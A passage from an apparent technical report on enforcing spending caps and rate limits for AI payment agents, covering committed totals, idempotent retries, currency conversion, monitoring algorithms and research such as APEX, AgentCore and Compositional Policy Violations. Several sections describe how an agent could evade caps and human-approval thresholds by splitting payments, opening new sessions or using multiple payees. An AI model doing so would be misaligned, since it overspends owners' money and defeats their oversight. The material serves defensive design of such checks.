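Adding the gross total's condition that the result is "paid" restricts the count to successful payments. This count can be much lower than the number of attempts. If the card of `buyer` has expired and the agent tries to pay Acme every ten seconds, it makes 360 attempts in an hour and spends $0, so a spending cap would never stop it.

Marqeta's limits normally exclude declined payments because the `approvals_only` setting, described in its API reference *Velocity Controls*, is on by default. Turning the setting off makes the control apply only to declined payments, though the name might suggest it would then cover both kinds. A business that wants to limit both therefore needs two controls. If one allows three approved payments a day and the other allows five declined ones, the agent can make up to eight attempts a day.

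A call also fails when the system enforcing the cap refuses it, so each refusal needs a "failed" result in the log. Suppose `buyer` has a committed total of $240 when it requests c5, which is for $90, and the system refuses. Without a "failed" result, the $90 stays in the committed total, bringing it to $330, and for hours even a $5 payment would exceed the cap.

If a rate limit counts refused calls, it can lock an agent out for as long as the agent keeps trying. That may be what the owner wants if the agent is guessing PINs, but not if it only has to wait until earlier payments leave the window. The token bucket described earlier avoids this problem because it removes no token for a refused call.

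### Budgets in APEX and AgentCore

Two recent systems for agent payments make different choices about which payment states count against a budget. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which an agent pays for access to data. The server answers the agent's first request with a price and a reference number. The agent pays and receives a short-lived token, which it can exchange for the data once. The design imitates UPI, India's system for instant bank payments, but no real money moves.

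Each payment in APEX goes through four states: challenged, initiated, settled and consumed. A payment is settled once the server has accepted it and consumed once the agent has used the token. Before a new payment, the system adds up the day's settled and consumed records and refuses the payment if it would bring the total above 100. It also refuses any single payment above 10.

Including both states makes sense, since otherwise a payment would stop counting as soon as the agent fetched its data. If an agent lets a token expire, the payment still counts as settled, which is correct for a spending cap because the agent has paid. But the total leaves out initiated payments, so a payment in progress uses none of the budget. In APEX, a payment is in progress for a fraction of a second at most. A bank transfer could take much longer, and a committed total would then be safer.

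In the tests, agents spent $550 without the limits and $400 with them. The saving depends on how many excessive payments the tests included, so it shows that the limits block payments but not how much a real agent would save.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) through which agents buy data and other online services, often for a few cents. AWS released it in preview in May 2026 and has since made it generally available. Each payment belongs to a session, which has an expiry time and can have a budget. According to AWS, the service deducts the amount from the budget before processing the payment and returns it if the payment fails.

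In an example from AWS, an agent has a $10 budget and buys information for $0.50, $1.20 and $0.80. The remaining budget falls from $9.50 to $8.30 during the second purchase and returns to $9.50 if that purchase fails. The service makes this deduction, called a reservation, before sending the call. Pending payments therefore count toward the cap, as in a committed total, which also matters when several calls run at once.

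The product documentation is more specific about failures. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* says that a payment doesn't use up budget if its signing fails after the deduction. The agent's wallet provider signs the transaction before the seller gets any money, and the agent receives a cryptographic proof, which it then shows to the seller. In the API reference, AWS's *ProcessPayment*, the only possible status of a payment is `PROOF_GENERATED`, which means the service has signed the transaction and returned the proof, according to AWS's *Process a payment*.

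The session budget therefore counts payments that have been signed, whether or not they settle. Returning the amount to the budget after a failed signing seems safe, because the seller can't collect without a proof. If the seller rejects a proof, the signing has still succeeded, so the documented rule doesn't return the amount. This may leave some of the budget unused, but a cap should overcount spending rather than undercount it, since the seller might still collect.

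An agent sometimes agrees to a payment before the amount is fixed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes an option called "upto", in which the agent accepts a ceiling and the seller charges for actual use at the end of the call. A committed total should include the ceiling until the final charge is known, and the final charge after that. If a call to a language model has a ceiling of $20 and costs $3, $17 becomes available under the cap again when the call finishes.

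The final amount of a card payment can also be higher than the amount first authorised. Marqeta gives the example of automated fuel pumps, which authorise the card before the driver takes any fuel. Its guide says the limit applies to the initial authorisation, but its API reference describes it as the maximum that can be "cleared", which is the final amount. A business that relies on the limit should probably test which amount Marqeta uses.

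### Timeouts and retries

After a timeout, the caller can't tell whether the request never arrived, the payee refused it, the payment is still in progress, or the payment went through but the reply got lost.

The safe assumption for a spending cap is that the money moved. If that assumption is wrong for c3, `buyer` has $60 less to spend until someone checks with Beta or the request leaves the window. If the system instead wrongly assumes that c3 failed, the agent can overspend by $60 without triggering an alarm.

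*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of what a customer-service agent has looked up and compares each proposed refund or order change with it. Only successful lookups update the record, so the agent has to read an order again after changing it. This avoids recording changes that never happened, but it isn't enough for a spending cap, because the record doesn't show a payment until the next lookup, and the money may already be gone by then.

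The record also has to stay up to date. Using the record raised the share of retail tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts from 24.6% to 41.2% with Kimi K2.5. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also change the data, the success rate on a single attempt fell for Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. One possible reason is that the user's changes made the record out of date.

If the agent retries the payment, an idempotency key can keep it from paying twice. The key is a unique value that the caller creates for one payment and sends with every attempt. The server stores the key with the result. When a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without making another payment. If `buyer` retries c3 with its original key, Beta still receives $60 in total, and the agent finally gets confirmation that the payment went through.

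The key should also be the call identifier in the log. Otherwise, a retry may count as a new payment in the log but not in the payment system, or vice versa. The table shows the committed total for `buyer` at 06:00 on Tuesday if the agent retried c3 on Monday evening and received a confirmation.

| Key sent with the retry | Identifiers in the log | Money moved | Committed total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
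| same key | one | $330 | $330 |
| same key | two | $330 | $390 |
| new key | one | $390 | $330 |
| new key | two | $390 | $390 |

If the log has two identifiers for one payment, the only result recorded for the first is a timeout, so the committed total counts the $60 twice and can cause a false alarm. Logging two payments under one identifier is worse, because Beta receives $120 and the log shows only $60. Using the key as the identifier prevents both mistakes.

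All this works only if the caller keeps the key. AgentCore accepts the key as an optional `clientToken`, and AWS's sample code creates a random token inside the payment call itself. This works for a single attempt, but a program that ran the same line again after a timeout would send a new token, and the service could not recognise the retry. AWS warns that agents may repeat a payment because of an unexpected retry. The program around the agent should therefore create the key before the first attempt and store it where it will survive a crash.

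APEX offers some protection against lost keys. If a retry has the same key, the agent gets back the token from the first payment. The server rejects a retry with a different key if the reference number is the same and the payment has already settled. However, an agent that starts over by asking for the data again gets a new reference number and can pay a second time.

Another option is to derive the key from what the payment is for, such as an invoice number. An agent that has no record of its first attempt and tries to pay the invoice again would then produce the same key. If c1 and c2 were both payments for the same $90 invoice, the shared key would have prevented c2. If they were two halves of a $180 invoice, it would have blocked the second half and left Acme $90 short, so the key would also need to include the instalment number.

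### Payments in other currencies

Amounts in different currencies must be converted before they are added, or a payment of 9,000 yen would count as $9,000. Capping the total in one currency is safer than making currency a grouping variable with a separate cap for each one, because every additional currency would then give the agent another allowance. Stripe converts foreign amounts to the card's currency when it evaluates a spending limit, but doesn't specify which exchange rate it uses.

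The exchange rate can determine whether a payment breaks the cap. Suppose `buyer` has spent $160 and then pays an €80 bill. If a euro costs $1.10 when the agent makes the request, the payment is worth $88 and the total is $248. If the euro rises to $1.15 by the time the payment settles, the payment is worth $92 and the total is $252.

The exchange rate at the time of the request is the best choice for a cap, because a program has to decide before it knows any later rate. The log should store the converted amount with the request so that the total doesn't change later. If the monitor converted old payments again at each day's rate, the total could pass $250 overnight without a new payment. The owner can allow for rate changes before settlement by adding a margin of a few percent to foreign payments or setting the cap slightly lower.

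A refund should use the exchange rate of the original payment. If Beta refunded the €80 at $1.15 per euro, the net total would fall by $92 although the payment had added only $88, and the agent would gain $4 of room under the cap. An agent that repeatedly paid and got refunds while the euro was rising could gain a little more room each time.

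## Splitting one payment into many

Splitting means making several smaller payments in place of one that would break a limit. In the example log, `buyer` spent $330 despite the $100 per-call limit, because no payment was larger than $90. A spending cap can prevent this, but only if all the smaller payments count toward the same total.

### How many calls it takes

An agent needs at least `T / L` calls, rounded up, to spend a total `T` under a per-call limit `L`. Spending $330 under a $100 limit therefore takes at least four calls, which is how many `buyer` made. Lowering the limit to $50 would raise the minimum to seven. An agent can make seven calls in a few seconds, so a lower limit hardly slows it down, and with enough calls it can reach any total.

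A rate limit changes this. If the agent may make at most `N` calls in a window, it can spend at most `N * L` in that window. The per-call limit is still necessary, because a rate limit alone allows a single payment of any size. If there is also a spending cap `S`, the most the agent can spend in the window is

`min(S, N * L)`

The table shows the results of applying several combinations to the example log when a program refuses every call that would break a rule. It leaves out the refund.

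| Rules for 24 hours, besides the $100 per-call limit | Most the agent can spend | Payments that go through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no bound | c1, c2, c3, c5 | $330 |
| three payments | $300 | c1, c2, c3 | $240 |
| $250 cap | $250 | c1, c2, c3 | $240 |
| four payments and $250 cap | $250 | c1, c2, c3 | $240 |
| two payments and $250 cap | $200 | c1, c2 | $180 |

The cap makes a difference only if it is lower than `N * L`. With two payments a day of at most $100 each, the agent can't spend more than $200, so a $250 cap has no effect. But a rate limit is a crude way to limit spending. A limit of three payments blocks a fourth payment of $5, while the $250 cap would allow fifty $5 payments.

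These bounds apply to one window, but an agent can also split a payment across several. Under a sliding cap of $250 in 24 hours, it can spend $1,000 over three days in four batches of $250, each 24 hours after the last. A cap therefore limits how fast the agent spends but not the total, though the slower pace gives the owner time to step in.

### Evidence from three studies

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe almost the same situation as the example log. A purchasing agent needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend at most $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, totaling $270. Kurady et al. call this a cumulative sum violation, since each purchase passes its own check but nothing checks the sum. Making the per-call check more accurate wouldn't help, because whether a purchase is allowed depends on earlier payments.

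Kurady and colleagues distinguish cumulative sum violations from "threshold laundering", in which a check on the total exists but runs too early. In their example, an insurer refers customers with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. A customer with $210,000 passes the check, and then a later document adds $75,000. A tip added after a card payment has passed its limit check is a similar case. The insurer can fix the problem by repeating the check at the end. With a cumulative sum violation, there is no check on the total to repeat, so someone has to add one.

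The three $90 purchases are a hypothetical example. They may not be a case of splitting, since the agent could have bought three unrelated things. Kurady and colleagues focus mainly on workflows where nobody is trying to evade a rule.

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated budget system with a daily limit of 500. They compared three kinds of check on five language models. The 90 test sequences were 30 attempts to split a payment, 30 attempts to change the limit or the agent's own privileges, and 30 ordinary payments.

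| Check | Attacks blocked | Ordinary payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| each call on its own | 50% with four models, 98.3% with the fifth | none |
| another language model as judge | 43.3% to 100%, depending on the model | none with four models, 6.7% with the fifth |
| running total, tested by a logic solver | 100% with all five models | none |

The paper labels the attack figures "accuracy", but its other scores are consistent with these figures being shares of the 60 attacks. The 50% would then be 30 attacks, which fits a check that blocked every attempt to change the rules and missed every split, although the published results don't separate the two. The 98.3% is harder to explain, because a check without memory can't add up payments. The fifth model, a version of Gemini Flash, probably tried things that the check could identify as forbidden from a single call.

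In one recorded run, an agent transferred 350 and then tried to transfer 250. The solver rejected the second transfer because it would have brought the running total to 600, above the cap of 500. The solver was hardly necessary, since adding the two amounts and comparing the sum with 500 gives the same result. The formal model also has no clock, so its total never falls and the test doesn't cover caps that apply over a time window.

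Wu and colleagues call their tests illustrative, and a sixth model produced no valid runs. A more important limitation is that they told the agents to split payments, so the results show which checks block splitting but not how often an agent would try it on its own.

In a much larger study, *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against payment agents using 14 models. People had written the attacks to win prize money in a public hacking contest. Each attack ran with and without a program that checks every transfer against a policy, which includes spending caps at two of the five difficulty levels.

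However, the study measures where the money went, not how much the agent spent. At the three levels that allow only certain recipients, agents without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, while agents with the check did so in none of 69,297. An agent without the check could have paid an approved recipient ten times the daily cap, and that run would not have been counted among the 140.

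None of the study's attack categories covers splitting, and the caps rarely mattered. Of the 187 transfers that the program refused at these levels, 148 had a forbidden recipient and only 13 broke a limit. At level 3, which has both a per-transaction and a daily cap, agents without the check requested a payment in 13 of 15,969 runs. Level 4 had far more payments, but the program approved 24,872 transfers across 24,814 runs with a payment, so at most 58 of those runs could have had more than one. Uchibeke discloses having founded the company that develops the check.

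None of the three studies recorded an agent splitting a payment unprompted. An agent could do so innocently, since if a tool rejects a $180 payment and gives $100 as the limit, two payments of $90 are an obvious way to finish the task. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving agents ordinary invoices above the limit, saying nothing about splitting, and counting how many invoices the agents split.

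### Which payments share a total

A cap prevents payment splitting only when the parts count toward the same total. If `k` groups, such as payees, cards or agents, have separate totals, each capped at `S`, total spending can reach `k * S`. The grouping variables in the formula define the groups.

Suppose the log has two more events at the same time point as each payment: `card(c, v)`, where `v` is the card the agent used, and `owner(c, o)`, where `o` is the person or company the agent works for. The table shows four ways to group payments.

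| Separate total for | Formula | How to get another $250 |
|---|---|---|
| each agent and payee | `[SUM_a c, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g, p)` | pay another payee |
| each agent | `[SUM_a c, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)](s; g)` | use another agent |
| each card | `[SUM_a c, g, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) (pay(c, g, p, a) AND card(c, v))](s; v)` | use another card |
| each owner | `[SUM_a c, g, p, a. ONCE[0,24h) (pay(c, g, p, a) AND owner(c, o))](s; o)` | open an account under another name |

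If the $250 cap applies to each payee separately, `buyer` breaks it only because three of its payments, totaling $270, went to Acme. If it had sent c5 to Beta instead, the totals would have been $180 for Acme and $150 for Beta, both within the cap, but the agent would still have spent $330. With ten payees, it could spend $2,500 without breaking the cap.

Grouping is weakest when the agent can create new groups. If each session has its own $250 budget and the agent can open sessions, it can spend $1,000 by opening four. The cap then has the same flaw as a per-call limit, except that the agent divides the total by `S` instead of `L`. Amazon's AgentCore, described in the previous section, has session budgets, so it matters who can open a session there.

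Kurady and colleagues point out that aliases and multiple accounts make it impossible to compute the right total, however complete the log is. Even with a good formula, an owner who opens a second account has a second budget until someone links the two accounts.

A coarser grouping closes these gaps, but then agents compete for the same money. Suppose `buyer` shares its $250 cap with a second agent, `booker`, which buys train tickets. By Monday night `buyer` has spent $240, so `booker` can't buy a $30 ticket until noon on Tuesday, when c1 and c2 leave the window. A malfunctioning agent, or an attacker who controls one, could stop the others from paying by using up the budget first.

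An owner can combine a cap for each agent with a cap for all of them. With `k` agents, individual caps of `S` and a common cap of `C`, the total is at most `min(C, k * S)`. However much the other agents spend, each agent can still count on

`C - (k - 1) * S`

as long as this is positive and no more than `S`. For example, four agents with caps of $250 and a common cap of $800 can spend $800 together. If three of them spend all they can, $50 is left for the fourth. To guarantee every agent its full $250, the common cap would have to be $1,000, and then it would add nothing to the individual caps. The owner has to choose between a lower total and a more reliable budget for each agent.

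### When any one of several policies is enough

An owner may also give one agent several policies, such as $100 a day for Acme and $150 a day for Beta. If a payment has to satisfy only one of them, it isn't obvious whether the agent can spend $150 or $250 a day in total.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that works this way, placed between an agent and the keys that sign its cryptocurrency payments. Each policy has eight checks, including a per-transaction limit, a list of allowed recipients, operating hours, and daily, weekly and monthly budgets. The protocol tries the agent's policies one at a time and approves the payment as soon as it passes all eight checks in one of them. If the payment fails every policy, the protocol asks the owner.

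According to Wang, an agent with several policies gets the union of their permissions. The budgets don't add up, however, because the program keeps totals for each agent and asset, not for each policy. If the agent first pays Acme $100, the Beta policy allows only another $50. If it first pays Beta $150, the Acme policy allows nothing. The total is $150 in both cases.

The same reasoning works for any number of policies. Each approved payment leaves the day's total at or below the daily limit of the policy it was approved under, so without the owner's approval the total can never exceed the largest daily limit among the agent's policies. If the program kept a separate total for each policy, the policy would be another grouping variable and the agent could spend $250.

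Limits for individual payees are stricter than they look when all payments count toward a shared total. Wang mentions per-vendor limits as a use for multiple policies, but once the agent has paid Beta $150, even a $1 payment to Acme needs the owner's approval. For a cap, this at least errs on the safe side.

Several policies together can allow something that none of them allows alone. Suppose one policy allows payments of up to $100 and a total of $250 a day, and another allows payments of up to $200 and a total of $200 a day. The agent can pay $200 under the second policy and then $50 under the first. The $250 total is within the first policy's daily limit, but that policy alone would not have allowed the $200 payment, and the second alone would not have allowed a total above $200.

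Budgets add up across assets. An asset in this protocol is a particular token on a particular blockchain, and the program doesn't convert between them. With a limit of 250 USDC on each of three blockchains, an agent could spend about $750. It can't raise that total by paying in other assets, because a payment in an asset without a stated limit fails the policy.

The protocol also prevents an agent from gaining a larger budget through sub-agents, because whatever a sub-agent spends counts against its parent's budget too. It doesn't detect collusion between a buying agent and a selling agent. Wang plans to test the protocol on 1,500 synthetic requests but hasn't reported any results, so all this describes only the design.

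### The law on splitting cash

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and customers can try to avoid a report by bringing in the cash in smaller amounts. US law requires banks to add up those amounts and makes it a crime to split them to avoid a report.

eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The customer's reasons don't matter, so a restaurant that deposits $4,000 three times in a day triggers a report just as a money launderer would. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a withdrawal doesn't offset a deposit. These are gross totals in the previous section's terms.

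Regulators also had to decide which transactions to add together. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, a bank must combine the transactions at all its domestic branches. It must also treat deposits made at night or over a weekend as if they were made on the next business day, so deposits of $4,000 on Saturday, $4,000 on Sunday and $3,000 on Monday count as $11,000 on Monday. Banks add up transactions by person rather than by account. In an example from official guidance, reprinted in QuickCEN's *Currency transaction report aggregation for businesses with common owner* (2012), someone deposits $11,000 in one day, of which only $5,000 goes into their personal account.

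The criminal rule, in govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reports. FindLaw's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum prison sentence as five years, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

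Suppose two people each deposit $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. The first owns a shop that takes in that much every day. The second had $19,000 on Monday and split it to avoid a report. Neither goes over $10,000 in a day, so the rule that adds up a day's deposits doesn't apply to either of them, but the second has committed a crime. Their deposits look identical in the bank's records, so no formula over those records can tell them apart.

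People who suspect splitting have to rely on other signs. In a 1988 Treasury ruling, reprinted in Chanrobles' *Appendix A to Part 103*, a bank teller notices a customer buying $9,000 to $9,900 in cashier's checks with cash every day. The purchases never exceed $10,000 in a day, but the customer tries to use a different teller each time and is reluctant to give a name or address.

A spending cap for an agent works like the adding rule in that nobody has to find out why the agent made four payments, or whether an AI agent can have a purpose in the legal sense. The cap is stricter in one respect, because going over it is a violation, while going over $10,000 in cash only leads to a report.

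### A rule that detects splitting

A cap doesn't prevent every kind of splitting. An agent can split a $180 purchase into two payments of $90 and stay within the $250 cap. If the $100 limit exists so that a person approves every larger purchase, as in the example from Kurady and colleagues, the agent has avoided that approval. Some of the synthetic requests that Wang plans to use raise a similar problem, because they stay within the budget but use up the daily allowance within minutes.

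A detection rule looks for payments that would have broken the per-call limit if the agent had made them as one. This version adds up an agent's payments to the same payee over 24 hours:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, s. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND [SUM_b d, b. ONCE[0,24h) pay(d, g, p, b)](s; g, p)) IMPLIES s <= 100`

The formula has the same form as a spending cap, with the per-call limit as the threshold and a separate total for each payee. In the example log, it raises an alarm at c2, when the total for Acme reaches $180, and again at c5, when that total reaches $270. The single payment to Beta raises no alarm.

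An alarm means only that the payments are worth reviewing, because c1 and c2 could also be separate orders or one payment made twice by mistake. The later refund of c1 might suggest a mistake, but it arrives 13 hours after the alarm.

The length of the window determines which splits the rule catches and which harmless payments it flags. The table compares the 24-hour version with one-hour and 32-day versions.

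| Payments to one payee | 1 hour | 24 hours | 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 invoice, two halves in the same second | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| $180 invoice, two halves two days apart | none | none | alarm |
| two unrelated $60 orders half an hour apart | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| $240 desk, three monthly instalments of $80 | none | none | alarms at the second and third instalments |

With the 32-day window, the second instalment brings the total to $160. The total is $160 again at the third, because the first instalment has left the window but the second has not. The seller may have offered these terms to every customer, but the agent has still made a $240 purchase without any payment above $100, which is what the rule is meant to detect.

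One solution is for the owner to approve the instalments once, at the start. If the log records this as `plan(g, p)`, the rule can skip the payments that follow:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, g, p, a, s. (pay(c, g, p, a) AND NOT (ONCE plan(g, p)) AND [SUM_b d, b. ONCE[0,32d) pay(d, g, p, b)](s; g, p)) IMPLIES s <= 100`

This exempts all later payments to that payee, including ones unrelated to the desk. A more careful version would include the plan's number in both the `plan` event and the payment. As with the events that set a spending limit, only the owner should be able to write the `plan` event.

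US cash-reporting rules deliberately cover instalments. The edition printed by GPO (2013) requires a business that receives cash to add up all payments for one transaction, or for related ones, over 12 months. The business must file a report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. An agent's payments could also be grouped by purpose if its log recorded an invoice number with each one. The two unrelated $60 orders would then no longer cause an alarm, but the two halves of the $180 invoice still would. However, a seller who cooperates with the agent could still split a purchase by issuing two invoices for it.

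Most payments aren't part of a split, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, of which five complete a split. If the rule flags all five and also 3% of the others, the owner gets about 35 alarms, 30 of them false. Wang warns that people who get many review requests, such as 50 in half an hour, may start approving them without looking carefully.

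For this reason, a detection rule seems better suited to asking for a review than to blocking payments automatically. An agent that knows the rule can also avoid it by waiting until the window has passed or by paying through a second payee. The rule is useful alongside a cap but can't replace it. If the agent spreads its payments over ten payees to avoid an alarm, a $250 cap on its total spending still covers all of them.

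## Computing window totals as events arrive

The simplest program for a 24-hour total would search the whole log at every time point, which takes longer as the log grows. Basin and colleagues describe an algorithm that reads the log once, in order, and stores only what it may still need.

### Adding up the stored payments

The spending cap sums the amounts in `ONCE[0,24h) pay(c, g, p, a)` for each agent. The monitor evaluates this from the inside out, first `pay`, then `ONCE`, then the sum. For `ONCE`, it stores a list in time order. Each entry has a timestamp and the tuples that satisfied `pay` at that time point. At every new time point, the monitor takes four steps:

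1. It deletes entries that are 24 hours old or older.
2. It adds an entry with the present timestamp and any new tuples.
3. It merges the tuples of all entries into one set.
4. It goes through the set and adds each amount to the subtotal of its agent.

Rules with `SINCE` also require the monitor to delete stored tuples whose condition has stopped being true. For the total since the owner's last approval, when the owner approves `buyer`, the monitor deletes all of `buyer`'s earlier payments. That rule has no time limit, so the monitor can store a single set without timestamps. If a window lies entirely in the past, such as `ONCE[91d,182d)`, the list must also hold payments from the last 91 days, which don't count yet.

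### Keeping a running total

The fourth step repeats almost the same additions at every time point. When a formula aggregates directly over `ONCE`, as the cap does, Basin and colleagues avoid the repetition by keeping each agent's subtotal from one time point to the next. The monitor adds each payment's amount when the payment enters the window and subtracts it when the payment leaves.

The table shows both methods applied to the example log, counting every `pay` event and ignoring the refund. We assume the agent looks up a price at noon on Tuesday, so the trace has a time point then.

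| Time point | Enters | Leaves | Adding up the stored payments | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00:00 | c1 | | 90 = 90 | 0 + 90 = 90 |
| Monday 12:00:00 | c2 | | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |
| Monday 22:00 | c3 | | 90 + 90 + 60 = 240 | 180 + 60 = 240 |
| Tuesday 01:00 | | | 90 + 90 + 60 = 240 | 240 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | c5 | | 90 + 90 + 60 + 90 = 330 | 240 + 90 = 330 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | | c1, c2 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 330 − 90 − 90 = 150 |

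The first method reads 15 amounts in all, while the running total changes six times. With 10,000 payments in the window, the first method would read 10,000 amounts at every time point, while the running total would usually need one addition and about one subtraction.

Both methods update the total only when the trace has a new time point. Without the price lookup at noon, the stored total would stay at $330 until the agent's next event. The verdicts would still be right, but a dashboard showing the stored total at 13:00 would be wrong.

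If the log contained two copies of c1, a program that stored only the running total would add the $90 twice. The formula counts the copies as one payment, so the monitor tracks how many stored entries contain each tuple. It adds the amount when that number rises from zero to one and subtracts it when the number returns to zero.

The committed total doesn't fit this shortcut because its formula combines two `ONCE` parts before summing, so the monitor would have to add up the combined table at each time point. A program written for the committed total could instead add the amount at the request and subtract it when the call fails or the request leaves the window, whichever happens first. If it subtracted the amount both times, the total would be too low and the agent could overspend.

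Rounding can also cause errors, because programs often store decimal amounts as floating-point numbers, which represent most of them only approximately. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then subtracting both leaves a tiny positive number instead of zero, and such errors can build up in a total that never restarts. A software package on JuliaHub avoids this build-up in its rolling totals because its method never subtracts, according to its documentation. For money, it is simpler to store whole cents and write the cap as 25000.

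### Maxima

Subtraction works for a sum because $330 minus $90 is the total of the remaining payments, whatever they are. It also works for counts, and for averages, since an average is a sum divided by a count. It doesn't work for a maximum, because when the largest payment leaves the window, the second largest can't be computed from its amount. *In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time* (Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider, 2020) notes that operators without an inverse such as subtraction are difficult to support efficiently.

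One solution is to keep a queue of payments that could still become the maximum. Once a later payment is at least as large as an earlier one, the earlier one can be dropped because it will leave the window first. When a payment arrives, the program starts at the back of the queue, removes every payment no larger than the new one, and then adds the new one to the back. It also removes payments from the front when they leave the window. The payment at the front is always the maximum.

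In the example log, c2 replaces c1 because it is just as large. The smaller c3 goes behind c2, so the queue contains $90 and $60. Then c5 replaces both. If c5 had been a $50 payment, the queue would have contained $90, $60 and $50, and the maximum would have dropped to $60 at noon on Tuesday.

Each payment enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the average processing time per payment is constant, however long the window. A single payment can still take much longer. After 1,000 payments, each smaller than the last, adding one larger than all of them means removing all 1,000 from the queue. DABA, an algorithm by Tangwongsan and colleagues, limits the work for each event to a constant amount. This matters for a system that has to respond within a fixed time, but probably not for an agent that makes a few payments an hour.

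Another method combines neighbouring events into blocks and reuses each block's result for as long as the whole block is in the window. It works for any associative operator, meaning one for which the grouping doesn't matter, as in `max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c))`. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu developed such an algorithm, which MonPoly uses to merge the stored tables for `ONCE`. *Formalization of an Algorithm for Greedily Computing Associative Aggregations on Sliding Windows* (Heimes, Traytel and Schneider, 2025) states that the algorithm applies the operator as few times as possible. The paper's machine-checked proof covers the correctness of the algorithm's results, but not this efficiency claim. Medians need a different method, because the medians of two blocks don't determine the median of both together.

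### One subtotal per time slice

All the exact methods store individual payments, so their memory use depends on how many payments the window contains. RTLola, a monitoring language used mainly for drones and aircraft, needs less. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring*, divide time into slices of equal length and store one subtotal for each slice. A 24-hour window with one-hour slices needs 24 subtotals, whether the agent makes ten payments or ten million. Slices also work for maxima, because the largest of the slice maxima is the largest payment overall. (Faymonville and colleagues list the maximum among the suitable functions in one section and among the unsuitable ones in the next.)

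RTLola calculates a sliding window only at fixed times (ticks), such as once a second. In *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2020) explains that this is deliberate, because an exact check could need unlimited memory, and that the monitor can miss a violation between ticks. For the example log, suppose the slices are 12 hours long and the ticks are at 03:00 and 15:00 UTC. The 24-hour total for `buyer` is $180 at 15:00 on Monday, $240 at 03:00 on Tuesday and $150 at 15:00 on Tuesday. The monitor reports nothing, although the total was $330 from 06:00 until noon on Tuesday.

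Even if the 24-hour total is within the $250 cap at every tick, it can reach $500 between ticks. The payments in the window at the last tick total at most $250, and so do the payments since then, because the next tick's window will include them. With hourly ticks, the monitor would miss $250 spent at 12:50 on Monday and another $250 at 12:10 on Tuesday. If the ticks are `z` hours apart, the monitor can miss only breaches whose payments are spread over more than `24 - z` hours. It catches all others, though its alarm may come up to `z` hours late. This limitation hardly matters with one tick a second. With hourly ticks, lengthening the window to 25 hours ensures that the monitor catches every breach of the 24-hour cap, but it also causes some false alarms.

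A program outside RTLola can use slices and still calculate the total at every payment. The oldest slice is then usually partly inside the window and partly outside. If the program counts all of it, the result satisfies

`total for 24 hours <= estimate <= total for (24 + z) hours`

where `z` is now the length of a slice. The estimate can cause false alarms but never misses a breach. The table shows how long c1 and c2 continue to count after noon on Tuesday, when they should leave the window.

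| Slice length | Subtotals stored for each agent | c1 and c2 count until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,441 | 12:01 |
| 1 hour | 25 | 13:00 |
| 12 hours, starting at 03:00 and 15:00 | 3 | 15:00 |

Using slices can take more time and memory than updating a total on every event. Faymonville and colleagues calculated average product ratings from 100,000 Amazon reviews. Updating the averages whenever a review arrived took 3.2 seconds and 89 MB. Updating them at fixed intervals took more than three minutes and over 700 MB, perhaps because the monitor had to update many products each time. An owner with many agents could have the same problem.

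Subtotals also lack call identifiers, so a program can't recognise a second copy of c1 unless it keeps a separate list. For most spending caps, the memory saved is probably not worth this drawback, since even thousands of payments fit easily. Slices make more sense for metered services with millions of calls. RTLola still uses windows of this kind, and one example in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calculates a three-second sum once a second.

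### Measurements from 2015

Basin and colleagues compared their extension of MonPoly with the ordinary database PostgreSQL and with STREAM, a research system that runs CQL queries. They ran their six test policies on artificial logs covering up to 2,000 days, with 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. They used only 100 users for the policy on peaks. All the tests ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the running times in seconds for 2,000 days.

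| Policy | STREAM | MonPoly extension | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-day sum | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| the same, with an on-off switch | 28 | 50 | over 3,600 |
| the same, with a limit set by each user | failed | 101 | over 3,600 |
| largest withdrawal compared with the average | failed | 110 | 3,458 |
| average number of withdrawals per user | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
| number of peaks (100 users) | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

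The MonPoly extension processed the log for the 31-day sum, which has about five million withdrawals, at roughly 100,000 withdrawals a second. Its running time grew in proportion to the length of the log. PostgreSQL took 22 times as long for 2,000 days as for 400, because it doesn't use the order of the events and has to compare each time point with withdrawals from the entire log. The MonPoly extension used less than 50 MB of memory for every policy, and longer logs didn't increase this.

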